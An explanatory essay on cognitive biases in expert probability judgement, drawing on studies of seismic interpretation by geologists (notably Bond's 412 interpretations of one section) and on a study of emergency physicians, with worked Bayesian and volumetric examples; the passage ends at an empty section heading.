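# Anchoring, availability and representativeness in expert probability judgement, with evidence from seismic, reservoir and other professional interpretation

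## Expert probabilities, seismic images and the three heuristics

In expert probability judgement, people who know a subject estimate how likely something is, or how large an unknown quantity may be, when there is too little data to settle the question. Oil companies ask geologists for the chance that an undrilled structure holds oil. Physicians estimate the chance that a patient has a disease before the test results come back. Psychologists have studied the errors in such judgements since the 1970s, and much of that work goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an article in *Science* by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They argued that people replace a hard question about probability with an easier mental operation. They described three of these shortcuts, or heuristics, which they called availability, representativeness and anchoring, and argued that each produces errors in a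 predictable direction.

Geologists and petroleum engineers are good subjects for testing that argument. They work from sparse data, routinely put numbers on their beliefs, and often find out whether they were right when a company drills a well.

### What a stated probability means

You can estimate a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a few hundred times, but you can't run repeated trials to find the chance that one particular sandstone, three kilometres down, contains oil. The sandstone either contains oil or doesn't, so a geologist who puts the chance at 30% is describing her own state of knowledge. A colleague who knows different things can give a different figure without either of them having made a mistake. The University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* gives the example of someone who rolls a die out of sight, tells one player nothing, and tells another that the number is even.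 The die has already landed, but the probability of a six is one in six for the first player and one in three for the second.

Statisticians call this subjective or personal probability. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), O'Hagan traces the theory at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and credits Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage with important later contributions. He uses "elicitation" for the process of turning what an expert knows into a probability distribution, which gives the likelihood of each possible value of a quantity.

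The formal theory ties belief to betting. If a geologist's probability of oil is 30%, she should be willing to pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the well finds oil. Her bets must also be consistent. If she would pay $30 for that ticket and $80 for one that pays $100 if the well is dry, she would spend $110 on the two and collect only $100 whatever the outcome. Probabilities that rule out such a guaranteed loss are called "coherent", and in the strict version of the theory any coherent set is as good as any other.

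Coherence is a weak requirement. Tversky and Kahneman imagined a gambler who thinks tails becomes more likely with each consecutive head. His probabilities can be perfectly coherent, yet they contradict his own belief that tosses are independent. Tversky and Kahneman wanted judgements to agree with everything else the judge knows, and conceded that no simple formal procedure can check this.

A more practical check is to compare many judgements with their outcomes, since one outcome is rarely enough. *Calibration of probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982) explains that a person who gives a proposition a probability of .7 is not refuted if it turns out to be false. But if the same person gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out to be true, something is wrong with the assessments. Private beliefs can therefore be tested, provided there are enough of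 them.

Independence matters here. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that assessors who do not learn the outcomes as they go along should expect their probabilities to match the frequencies only if they regard the events as independent. Geological prospects often are related. Ten undrilled structures that rely on the same source rock will tend to succeed or fail together, so ten failures there may reflect a single mistake.

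### Ranges, percentiles and calibration

Experts usually describe their probability distribution for a quantity, such as the number of barrels a field will yield, by giving a few percentiles. A percentile is a value that the true figure has a stated chance of falling below. If an engineer gives 20 million barrels as her 10th percentile and 120 million as her 90th, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the field will yield less than 20 million and a 10% chance that it will yield more than 120 million. The interval between the two figures is her 80% range.

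Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. If the engineer gives 80% ranges for ten different fields, about eight of the ten should contain the true value. If only three do, her ranges are almost certainly too narrow, which psychologists call overconfidence. With well-calibrated ranges and unrelated fields, three or fewer hits would occur less than once in a thousand sets of ten. Six hits would be far weaker evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated expert would score six or fewer about one time in eight. Small calibration tests can therefore detect gross errors but few smaller ones.

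An engineer can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much about any particular field. An engineer who gave every field in the world the same enormous 80% range, wide enough to contain the true value for eight in ten of them, would be perfectly calibrated, but the estimates would be useless.

Tversky and Kahneman doubted that experts would discover their own miscalibration on the job. To do so, experts would have to collect all the occasions on which they said "90%" and count how many came true, and people do not naturally sort their memories that way. Vague language makes this check impossible. McLane, Gouveia and colleagues (2008), in *Responsible Reporting of Uncertain Petroleum Reserves*, pointed out that "reasonably certain", the phrase then required for reporting proved reserves, is a probability statement. But until somebody attaches a number to the phrase, nobody can check whether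 "reasonably certain" volumes materialise as often as they should.

The petroleum industry does attach numbers, but a reader trained in statistics can badly misread them. In ordinary statistical usage P10 is the 10th percentile, the low figure, and the glossary on PetroWiki, the online encyclopedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), defines it that way. But in SPE's *Petroleum Resources Management System*, the industry's common rulebook for classifying oil and gas quantities, P90 is the low estimate and P10 the high one, because the percentage is the chance that the recovered quantity will equal or *exceed* the figure. As DNV's *Terminology explained* notes, the P10 of one convention is exactly the P90 of the other. Explorers also use the P10/P90 ratio to measure spread. According to GEO ExPro's *Why P10/P90 prospect ratios are meaningless without involving the geology*, many exploration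 departments expect it to be 40 to 50 in frontier areas and 5 to 10 near existing fields. Under the statistical convention the ratio could not be above one, because P10 is the low figure. The term "10th percentile" avoids the confusion because it always means the low figure.

### Revising a probability

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing a probability when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds:

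odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. In an invented basin, one trap in five holds oil, so the odds on oil in any given trap are 1 to 4. An unusually bright seismic reflection appears over 60% of the traps with oil and over 20% of the dry ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A geologist who sees a bright reflection should move to odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

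So the evidence favours oil three to one, but the trap is still more likely to be dry because the base rate is one in five. The base rate is how common the outcome was before anyone looked at this trap.

### The three heuristics

**Availability** is judging how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. A person might gauge the risk of heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This often works, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But vivid and recent events are easy to recall too, whatever their frequency. For example, a geologist who has spent two years mapping salt structures can easily recall them.

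**Representativeness** is judging probability by resemblance. A prospect that looks like a famous producing field seems likely to be another one. Resemblance is evidence and belongs in the likelihood ratio, but it carries no information about the base rate. The bright reflection in the invented basin looks equally like oil whether one trap in five is productive or one in fifty.

**Anchoring** is the influence of a starting value on a later estimate. People start from an available number and typically adjust it too little. The number may come from the wording of the question, a half-finished calculation or last year's estimate. Geologists also use the word for staying too close to a first explanation of the data. This conceptual anchoring need not involve a number, and it may not arise from the same mental process.

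Tversky and Kahneman called the heuristics "highly economical and usually effective" and compared them to the way the eye judges distance. The eye treats sharper objects as nearer, which is sensible because distant objects usually do look less sharp. On a hazy day the same rule makes everything seem farther away than it is, and someone who knows the weather can predict the direction of the error. In an earlier version of the article, a 1973 technical report with the same title, they also wrote that people are mostly unaware of such rules and cannot switch them off, but can learn to recognise the situations in which an impression is likely to mislead. For example, a climber on a very clear day can allow for the summit being farther away than it looks.

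For professional work, the most important claim in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article is that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases "when they think intuitively". Statistical training, they wrote, protects against elementary errors such as the gambler's fallacy, but not against errors in problems whose structure is harder to see. Their evidence came largely from people with research or statistical training answering questions about samples and predictions. This is good evidence that statistical training doesn't eliminate intuitive biases, but much weaker evidence about a geologist who spends months on one data set, with software, colleagues and a review meeting at the end. Only tests on such people can show whether they have the same biases in their work.

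### Bias, scatter and motive

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic discrepancy between the answer a formal rule gives and the answer the expert gives. Random scatter is a different kind of error. Suppose a field will eventually yield 50 million barrels. Four engineers who estimate 30, 45, 55 and 70 million are all wrong, but their errors are scattered around the true value and cancel when averaged. Another four who estimate 70, 75, 80 and 85 million agree more closely, but all their estimates are too high, so averaging does not remove the error they share.

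A motivational bias, by contrast, arises because the judge wants a particular answer. One of Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's examples is a contractor who underestimates costs to win a bid. The bias need not be deliberate, and they note that estimates of how long a software project will take are often too optimistic even when nobody gains by misstating them. An exploration geologist whose prospect competes with others for a drilling budget has a reason to see it as large.

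Tversky and Kahneman said explicitly that they were studying cognitive rather than motivational biases. Several of the errors they reported occurred even though the experimenters paid people for correct answers. The two kinds of bias are much harder to separate outside the laboratory. If a company's fields keep turning out smaller than forecast, nobody can tell from the record alone whether a forecaster anchored on a high first estimate or wanted the well drilled. Specialists also disagree about which biases are cognitive. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt classify confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and use evidence that supports what one already believes, as motivational, while the structural geologist Clare Bond (2015), in *Uncertainty in Structural Interpretation*, discusses it among the cognitive biases.

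### What a seismic section shows

A seismic section is an image of a vertical slice of the subsurface, made from reflected sound. A survey crew sends sound waves into the ground, and some of the sound reflects wherever the physical properties of the rock change. Instruments at the surface record the echoes, and geophysicists combine many of them into a picture made of roughly parallel bands. The horizontal axis is distance. The vertical axis is commonly two-way time, the seconds sound takes to travel down and back. Converting time to depth requires assumptions about how fast sound travels through each layer.

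An interpreter mainly draws horizons and faults on this picture. A horizon is a band that she follows across the image because she takes it to be the boundary of a particular rock layer. A fault is a break along which the rock on one side has slid past the rock on the other. It often appears as a line where the bands stop and resume at a different level.

Whether a set of horizons and faults makes sense together depends on the tectonic setting, meaning the kind of movement that deformed the rock. In extension, the crust stretches and blocks drop down along faults. In thrusting, the crust shortens and one block rides up over another. Inversion is extension followed by shortening, so a block that dropped along a fault is later pushed back up it. In strike-slip, blocks slide past each other sideways. In salt movement, buried salt flows slowly under pressure, causing the layers above it to dome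 in one place and sag in another.

Bond describes a simple check for telling the tectonic settings apart. The interpreter matches the layers on either side of the disturbed zone to find the level at which a layer lay before deformation. The rock has undergone extension where the layer now sits below that level, and shortening where it sits above. A structure that shows both has undergone inversion.

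Even so, one image can support several sound interpretations. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007) demonstrated this in *What do you think this is?* with an artificial seismic section. They built it from a computer model of an inverted fault, so they knew the answer, and designed it to allow other realistic interpretations. Before giving it to anyone, they sketched some of these themselves, including a fold above a thrust, a strike-slip structure and a body of salt squeezed between the layers. They called this range of possible geological explanations "conceptual uncertainty" and argued that it can matter more than any error in placing a particular horizon or fault.

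Some of the ambiguity is geometric. A vertical section cannot directly show strike-slip movement, which runs into or out of the page. Much of the rest comes from how the image is made, and Bond gives several examples. Reflection surveys image flat layers best, and processing often assumes that most layers are nearly flat and continuous, so the image tends to be poorest where the beds are steep, which is usually where the structure is complicated. Broken rock around a fault disturbs the reflections that would otherwise show where the fault is. The image also cannot show whether two faults join if the offset at the junction is smaller than the survey can resolve. Most interpreters also work on a vertically stretched display, which makes the true slope of a fault hard to judge.

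Wells give firmer information, but only along the line of the hole. Bond cites a folded and thrust-faulted structure in the Niger Delta that geologists had modelled from seismic images and one well. When the company drilled an offshoot from that well, the new data changed both the model and the predicted reserves.

### From an interpretation to a drilling decision

An interpreter's lines on a set of sections become surfaces, and software fills the space between them to make a three-dimensional model of the rock. The model gives the volume of the trap, the body of porous rock in which oil could have collected. The oil in place is that volume multiplied by the share that is good reservoir rock, the share of that rock that is pore space, and the share of the pore space that oil fills, then divided by a factor for the oil's shrinkage on its way to the surface.

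Only part of the petroleum in a reservoir will ever come out. According to SPE's rulebook, early estimates of that fraction may rest largely on analogous projects. In practice, someone picks a known field as an analogue and uses its recovery fraction.

How an interpreter reads a single fault can largely determine the estimate of recoverable oil. Bond compares two interpretations of the same fault that place different layers against each other. Oil may leak across the fault where sandstone touches sandstone, but the fault may hold the oil in where sandstone touches a tight rock such as shale. Suppose, with invented but ordinary numbers, that the trap contains 400 million cubic metres of rock if the fault seals and 150 million if it leaks. Half of the rock is good reservoir, a fifth of that is pore space, oil fills three quarters of the pores, the shrinkage factor is 1.25 and 30% of the oil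 is recoverable. The recoverable oil is then about 45 million barrels if the fault seals and about 17 million if it leaks.

The company also needs to estimate its chance of getting any oil or gas at all. In SPE's scheme, this is the chance of geologic discovery multiplied by the chance that the company will develop what it finds. GEO ExPro's *What are we risking and why is it important?* argues that this chance must be kept separate from the range of volumes, which applies only if the well succeeds. It warns that mixing the two leads explorers to predict volumes that are too large.

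If the chance of discovery is 30% and the chance of development is 80%, the overall chance is 24%. At $8 per recoverable barrel before the cost of exploration, the sealing interpretation has an expected value of about $86 million and the leaking one about $33 million. If the well costs $60 million, the company drills under the sealing interpretation but not under the leaking one. Either decision could be a mistake, and CSEG Recorder's *Interview with Clare Bond* identifies a dry well and a missed opportunity as possible results of ignoring the alternative interpretations.

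## Thinking of possible explanations: the availability heuristic

A geologist can weigh an alternative explanation of a seismic section only if she thinks of it, which depends largely on what she has seen and how well she remembers it. Most of the experiments behind the availability heuristic test whether people overestimate how common something is when examples come to mind easily. Interpreters also face an earlier problem, because they give no probability at all to an explanation they never think of. Tversky and Kahneman mentioned this in 1974, writing that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking if some of its dangers are hard to conceive of or don't occur to them.

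### Frequency and ease of recall

The main evidence comes from *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), which reported ten studies on about 1,500 people, mostly university and high-school students. In one study, participants heard a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 to less famous people of the other, such as Lana Turner. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. Other participants heard the same recordings and wrote down every name they could remember. On average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones, so the error favoured the names that were easier to recall. The experiment cannot show how large the error was, because the true totals differed by one name and participants only had to say which was larger.

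In another study, 152 participants judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants thought that most of them were more common in first place. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by suggesting that people search their memory for words by first letter, so "road" comes to mind more easily than "car" when they look for words with an R in them.

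The choice of letters is a problem for this explanation. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, and they took all five test letters from those eight. Somebody who knew only that consonants are usually more common in first place would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five test letters. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider set of letters on German speakers, whose estimates roughly followed the true frequencies but with smaller differences between letters. This pattern fitted the estimates better than either of two versions of the availability account. The letter study is not the best demonstration of availability, though it is probably the most famous.

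The committee problem is harder to explain without the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of two, and how many of eight, could be formed from ten people. The median guesses were 70 and 20, respectively. The correct answer is 45 for both, because each choice of two members leaves a different group of eight. Tversky and Kahneman argued that small committees are easier to imagine. It is easy to see how ten people can be split into five separate pairs, but any two committees of eight must share at least six members, which makes them harder to tell apart.

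This case is closer to an interpreter's work than the list of names, because the participants constructed examples rather than remembering them. An interpreter also constructs possible explanations for a disturbed zone on a seismic section. A single thrust takes one step to imagine and inversion takes two, so by the same reasoning the thrust should seem more probable than it is, whatever the geology.

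The way a question is asked can bring out or suppress availability bias, so an expert who shows it in one task may not show it in another. Tversky and Kahneman showed participants a diagram of six rows, each with five Xs and one O, and asked them about paths that pick one symbol from each row. Most participants (54 of 73) thought that paths made entirely of Xs outnumbered paths with exactly one O, although about 33% of paths are all Xs and 40% have one O. When the researchers presented the same problem as a card game, with five sixths of the cards marked X, 71 of 82 participants put the outcomes in the correct order. The diagram drew attention to individual paths, of which the all-X path is the easiest to trace, while the card game drew attention to the overall proportion of Xs.

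### Ease and number

Tversky and Kahneman defined availability by ease of recall, but they measured it mostly by counting the examples people could produce. In the study of famous names, nobody can separate ease from number, because a participant who finds the women's names easier to remember also remembers more of them.

They did show that people have some sense of how easily they could recall examples before they recall any. Participants had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimate correlated at 0.93 with the average number people then listed. Similarly, a geologist may feel that she could name plenty of inverted faults before she has named one.

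Schwarz and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the effect of how easily examples come to mind from the effect of how many are recalled. They asked some people to recall six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is fairly easy, and others to recall twelve, which is hard. Those who listed twelve had twice as much evidence of their own assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed six, presumably because they took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that there weren't many. Fox (2006) found the same pattern in a classroom, where students who had to think of ten criticisms of a course rated it more favourably than students who had to think of two.

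The effect has held up reasonably well. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 263 studies that compared listing a few examples with listing many, and found a medium-sized average effect and signs that journals had favoured positive results. The feeling of ease accounted for roughly a third to a half of the effect in the standard version of the experiment, so other things must contribute too.

A reviewer who asks a geologist for ten alternative explanations might make her more confident in her original one, if she gets stuck at three and concludes that there is little else it could be. It may be better to ask for two or three.

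### Links that are not in the data

Availability may also explain why people see connections between things that are not connected, an effect the psychologist Loren Chapman called illusory correlation. He showed people pairs of words, with every word from one set appearing equally often with every word from the other. He warned them beforehand that they would have to report how often each pair had appeared, but they still thought "bacon" had appeared with "eggs" more often than with "tiger".

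He and Jean Chapman then tried it with clinical material. They gave people with no clinical training a set of invented patients, each with a diagnosis and a drawing of a person that the patient had supposedly made. The participants greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes. They saw the same link that clinicians of the time believed in, though nobody had validated it and it was not in the data. They still saw it even when the Chapmans arranged the data so that suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes less often than others.

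Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how often two things have occurred together by how strongly one brings the other to mind. Repetition strengthens such associations, but so does meaning, and people can't easily tell which they are relying on. In a test with pairs of personality traits, people correctly completed 41% of the related pairs, such as "selfish" and "greedy", and 19% of the unrelated ones. They also thought the related pairs had appeared more often, but this bias was slight, and their judgements of frequency were generally accurate.

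A related error requires no prior belief at all. People often judge whether a sign predicts an outcome by how many times they have seen the two together, and pay little attention to the cases where one or the other was missing. Steve Begg, an emeritus professor at the University of Adelaide who trains oil and mining professionals, has turned this into an exercise. Begg (2025), in *Biases and their value-destroying impacts*, describes an invented technology called High Spot that is supposed to detect commercial hydrocarbons. A company has tried it at 25 places and found the following:

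| | Hydrocarbons present | Hydrocarbons absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Spot signal | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No signal | 4 | 1 | 5 |

High Spot gave a signal in 20 places, and 16 of them (80%) had hydrocarbons. A geologist would remember those 16 successes. But four of the five places without a signal (also 80%) had hydrocarbons too, so a signal from High Spot does not change the chance of finding them.

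The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. High Spot gave a signal at 16 of the 20 places with hydrocarbons and at four of the five places without hydrocarbons, so the probability of a signal is 0.8 in both cases and the ratio is 1. The odds on hydrocarbons are therefore 4 to 1 both before and after a signal. If only one of the five places without a signal (the bottom row of the table) had contained hydrocarbons, the same 16 successes would have been decent evidence in High Spot's favour.

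In practice the bottom row is often empty. A company that drills only where its favourite indicator is positive can't learn how often it would have succeeded elsewhere, however carefully it keeps records. Begg's table has only five cases in that row. If hydrocarbons occurred in half of all places without a signal, four or more of five cases would still be successes about 20% of the time. So the table gives no reason to believe in High Spot, but five cases are too few to prove it worthless.

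### Recent cases and first-hand evidence

O'Hagan argues in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that experts' judgements depend too much on evidence they can easily recall, which tends to be recent evidence and evidence they helped to produce. A geologist who spent a month describing rock samples from one well will remember that well better than twenty others she knows from reports. Baddeley, Curtis and Wood suggest in *An introduction to prior information derived from probabilistic judgements* that geologists may also recall the most attractive or complex examples they have seen in the field and forget the ordinary ones they meet more often.

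Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is supported by an experiment. O'Hagan tested some other biases on people attending his courses, but for availability he relies on the general argument. First-hand evidence can deserve extra weight, since the person who collected the data usually knows their flaws. To show that experts give recent cases too much weight, a researcher needs to know what each expert saw, when, and what she did next.

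Hospital records contain that information. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied 416,720 visits by patients with shortness of breath, seen by 7,370 emergency physicians at 104 US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Shortness of breath can be caused by a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous but uncommon blood clot in the lungs. Physicians tested for one in 9.0% of these visits and diagnosed one in about 1%. Ly asked whether a physician who had just diagnosed a pulmonary embolism would test more of her next patients for it.

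In the ten days after the diagnosis, physicians tested 1.4 percentage points more of their patients with shortness of breath than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.34). That is about 15% more testing than usual, or one extra test for every 70 or so of these patients.

The design rules out several other explanations. Ly compared each physician with herself, so differences in caution between physicians can't explain the result. Patients who arrived before and after the diagnosis were similar in age, sex and the recorded risk factors for a clot. Testing for clots did not detectably change after a physician diagnosed a collapsed lung, a different emergency. Physicians also did not order noticeably more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing a clot, so they had not started testing more for everything. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation here than elsewhere,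 because patients cannot sue these physicians in civil court for malpractice.

It is less clear that the physicians were making a mistake. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were unnecessary or the physicians had been testing too little before. A physician who has just caught a clot may have learned something useful about how clots present.

If the effect vanished quickly, learning would be an unlikely cause. Ly found no statistically significant increase in any of the 10-day periods after the first, but the confidence intervals for those periods were wide enough to include an increase of the same size. Some of the effect may have lasted, because testing was 0.87 points higher over the 60 days after the diagnosis than over the 60 days before. An increase of 1.4 points that lasted only ten days would average less than a quarter of a point over 60 days. The two comparisons use different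 baselines, so this arithmetic is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that physicians returned to their usual testing rate after ten days.

This is still the best evidence that a recent case changes what professionals do in their ordinary work. The effect is small, though, and Ly measured whether physicians ordered tests, not how likely they thought a clot was.

### 412 interpretations of one seismic section

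The best-known evidence on geologists comes from an artificial seismic section that Bond and colleagues built using a model of an inverted fault. In 2005 and 2006 they handed out printed copies at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East, and collected 412 interpretations. According to AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists, about half of the people in Bond's studies came from industry and half from academia. They ranged from undergraduates to professionals with more than 15 years of experience.

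Each person gave a single interpretation and answered questions about their training and background. They did not know where the section was supposed to come from, and many asked. The researchers had created the section by computer modelling and said so on the back, but few of the participants who talked to them seemed to have noticed.

Bond and colleagues sorted the answers by tectonic setting. Thrusting was the most common, at 26%. Inversion, the correct answer, came second at 21%, and only about half of the participants who gave it showed it on a single fault, as in the model. Another 8% drew salt or mud pushing up through the layers, 6% drew extension, 2% drew strike-slip and 5% drew something else, such as a reef. The remaining 32% were too unclear to classify.

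The researchers concluded from this that 79% of participants had applied the wrong concept. That figure is too high, because it counts every unclassifiable answer as wrong. To avoid reading their own ideas into the drawings, they required explicit evidence of how the rock had moved, such as offset layers, arrows or written labels. Someone who had inversion in mind but drew only the faults would have been classed as unclear. Of the answers they could classify, 31% showed inversion and 38% showed thrusting. A wrong answer could also be reasonable, since the image allowed other sound interpretations.

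The experiment shows how widely trained people can differ over one image. More than two thirds of participants marked each of the two main fault segments, which appeared as strong signals. Almost as many (62%) marked a patch with hardly any data, and many labelled it as gas or as rising salt or mud. In the model it was a small branch of one of the faults. On a real prospect, labelling such a patch as gas could contribute to a decision to drill.

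#### Did specialists see their specialism?

If availability drives interpretation, a geologist who works on thrusts should see thrusts. Bond and colleagues asked participants for their main field of expertise, left out those who named more than one, and compared each group of specialists with everybody else:

| Field of expertise | Specialists who gave the matching answer | Others who gave that answer |
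|---|---|---|
| Thrusting | 29% | 27% |
| Inversion | 25% | 20% |
| Extension | 10% | 3% |
| Salt or mud movement | 13% | 7% |
| Strike-slip | 0% | 3% |

Four of the five differences go in the predicted direction. If specialism had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, four or more would do so about one time in five. The researchers note that not all the differences are statistically significant. The thrust comparison is especially weak. The gap was two points, and with, say, 100 thrust specialists and 200 others, chance alone would often produce a gap of five or more. Extension specialists were three times as likely as others to see extension, but nine out of ten of them saw something else.

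Bond and colleagues also describe individual cases that fit the theory well. Two people with more than 15 years of experience mistook the same features near the top of the section for faults. The thrust specialist called them thrusts, and the extension specialist called them extensional faults. A doctoral student working on salt drew a salt dome, and a master's student in sequence stratigraphy, the study of how layers of sediment build up as sea level changes, drew a reef. These cases illustrate what availability bias would look like, but they don't show how common it is, because they were picked out afterwards from 412 interpretations, some of which were bound to match the interpreter's specialism.

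The test was also crude, because the questionnaire asked about main expertise rather than recent work. The researchers illustrate availability bias with a geologist who has just spent six months looking at fold and thrust belts, but a thrust specialist might have spent the past six months on salt. Ly knew which case each physician had just seen, so the medical study is a much better test of recency.

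Thrusting was the most common answer in every group of specialists, including those who did not work on thrusts, so availability linked to specialism cannot explain its popularity. The researchers suggest that the image may have favoured a thrust interpretation, perhaps because it happened to look like a thrust. If so, the specialists who gave the most common wrong answer were judging by resemblance.

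#### Experience and technique

Participants with more than 15 years of experience did no better than students, with 76% of each group giving an incorrect answer. Experience may affect confidence, however. In her interview with AAPG Explorer, Bond said that more experienced geoscientists were more willing to identify and label features, whether or not they were right.

The number of techniques participants used made much more difference. Bond and colleagues distinguished five: drawing along features such as faults, tracing horizons, drawing straight lines or "sticks", annotating with arrows and labels, and adding sketches or written explanations.

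| Techniques used | Participants | Share who found inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 13% |
| 2 | 202 | 25% |
| 3 | 31 | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% |

The 100% in the last row means little, because it comes from two people. Even if each had only a 52% chance of success, like the group above them, both would succeed more than a quarter of the time. But the rise from 13% to 25% to 52% is too steep to be luck. The researchers believe the number of techniques reflects how intensively each person questioned the data. On this view, someone who traces the layers, marks the faults and then sketches how the structure formed is more likely to notice that a simple thrust doesn't work.

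Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers classified answers. They could classify an answer only if it had offsets, arrows or labels, and they counted drawing arrows and labels as a technique. To count as inversion, a drawing had to show both extension and thrusting, which takes more marks than showing one of them. So people who drew more were more likely to get credit for what they were thinking. Comparing techniques only among the answers that the researchers could classify would show how much of the rise remains. People also chose their own techniques, and the better interpreters may have known more of them. Later studies of technique, which belong with training, help to separate these explanations.

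### Fault models in textbooks

Most geologists see faults in textbooks long before they interpret one on a seismic section, so if availability matters, the textbook pictures should affect what students draw. *The importance of structural model availability on seismic interpretation* (Alcalde, Bond and colleagues, 2017) counted the faults illustrated in ten structural geology textbooks. The books showed 429 normal faults, which form in extension, and 380 reverse faults, which form in shortening. They also showed 126 strike-slip faults but only 11 inverted faults, about 1% of the total.

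They also counted planar faults, which run straight through the rock, and curved faults, which change slope with depth. Curved faults were slightly more common overall, but the introductory chapters mostly showed planar ones and the advanced chapters mostly showed curved ones. A student who read only the introductory chapters would think of faults as planar.

Alcalde and colleagues then asked master's students at the University of Aberdeen to interpret a major fault near the middle of a seismic section, before and after a two-week course in structural geology. They collected 73 interpretations before the course and 85 after it, from two successive years of students.

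| Type of fault drawn | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49% | 42% |
| Inverted | 23% | 39% |
| Reverse | 26% | 12% |

The fall in normal faults is small enough to be due to chance. The increase in inverted faults is harder to attribute to chance, though the evidence is not overwhelming. If the two sets of drawings were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. After the course, students also drew more curved faults in the deep part of the section and extended their faults further down into areas where the image was poor.

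The course may well have made inverted faults more available. They made up 6% of the faults in the lectures, but a much larger share of the 22 in the practical exercises. The paper's text gives five and its table implies nine. Either share is far above the 1% in the textbooks. Alcalde and colleagues suggest that working through an example makes it easier to recall than looking at a picture does.

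However, the course also taught students how to recognise an inverted fault, including the check that compares a layer's present level with its level before deformation. A student who applies this check correctly will draw more inverted faults for a good reason. No comparison group learned the checks without seeing the examples, and the researchers did not score the answers as right or wrong. The students were also interpreting the same image for a second time.

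The drawings students made before the course raise a similar doubt. Alcalde and colleagues attribute the large number of normal faults in them to the textbooks. But their data came from the Gulf of Suez, where the crust has stretched and normal faults are very common. Students who drew a normal fault may have been copying their textbooks or reading the image sensibly.

The textbook counts also explain the results of Bond's experiment poorly. Inverted faults are rare in textbooks, which is consistent with most participants missing the inversion. But normal faults are the most common kind in textbooks, and only 6% of participants drew extension. More than four times as many drew thrusting, although the books contain slightly fewer reverse faults than normal ones.

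This points to a general weakness in explanations that appeal to availability. Baddeley and her co-authors expect geologists to remember complex and striking examples, while Alcalde and colleagues expect them to remember simple ones from the first chapters they read. Either can happen, since vividness and repetition both help memory. But if both complex and simple drawings count as evidence of availability bias, the theory predicts nothing. A proper test has to establish in advance which examples each interpreter finds easiest to recall, which neither of these seismic studies did. For example, researchers could randomly assign geologists different practice cases and then show them all the same section.

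Direct evidence of availability bias among geologists is thin, although *Subjective uncertainty and biases* (2022), a chapter in a book on interpreting seismic data, names it as one of four key biases in the field. The laboratory evidence that ease of recall can distort judgements of frequency is much stronger, and Ly's study makes it reasonable to expect modest effects in professional work, probably including geology.

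### How the bias appears in a written interpretation

Availability bias leaves few direct traces, because the explanations that an interpreter failed to think of do not appear in her report. A reviewer has to look for indirect signs. Suppose a geologist writes:

> The structure is a fold above a thrust, much like the three we mapped last year in the neighbouring block. The bright reflection at its crest resembles those that coincided with gas in four of our wells. We interpret the zone of poor data beneath it as a gas chimney.

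Every sentence of this passage could be true, but it mentions only one tectonic setting and gives no reflection or layer offset that counts against extension or inversion. All the comparisons come from the author's own recent work, so a reader can't tell whether she chose those structures because they were the best match or because she had just mapped them. She counts four wells where a bright reflection coincided with gas, but leaves out the bright reflections that turned out to be dry and the wells that found gas without one. She also confidently labels a part of the image that contains almost no information.

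These signs don't prove bias. She may have considered inversion carefully and left it out to save space. Her familiar model may also be right, in which case its availability helped her. AAPG Explorer gives the example of an interpreter who favours basin subsidence and will do well wherever subsidence is part of the correct answer. A reviewer can use the signs to decide what to ask, such as how many bright reflections the company has drilled in total and how many of those wells were dry.

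An evidence dossier, a shared file that experts read before they give their probabilities, can remind them of older and less familiar cases. Listing the alternatives separately also affects the probabilities, because people tend to give too little probability to outcomes grouped as "other". It helps to list them early, because once everybody is defending the first explanation, conceptual anchoring can keep an interpreter close to it even after she has thought of a better one.

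The simplest check is to ask the geologist to sketch a second structure that would produce the same image. If she can do it in five minutes, the alternative was available, and her report should say why she rejected it. If she can't, a colleague who works on a different kind of geology should try.

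## Keeping or revising the first interpretation

Interpreters of a seismic section usually commit to something early, such as the direction in which the faults slope, and fit the rest of the drawing around it. The risk is conceptual anchoring, or staying too close to that early commitment. But staying fairly close is often sensible, because first interpretations are often good and an interpreter who abandoned hers whenever a reflection didn't fit would never finish. To demonstrate bias, a study must therefore show both that people kept their first interpretation and that they should have changed it.

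### From numbers to geological models

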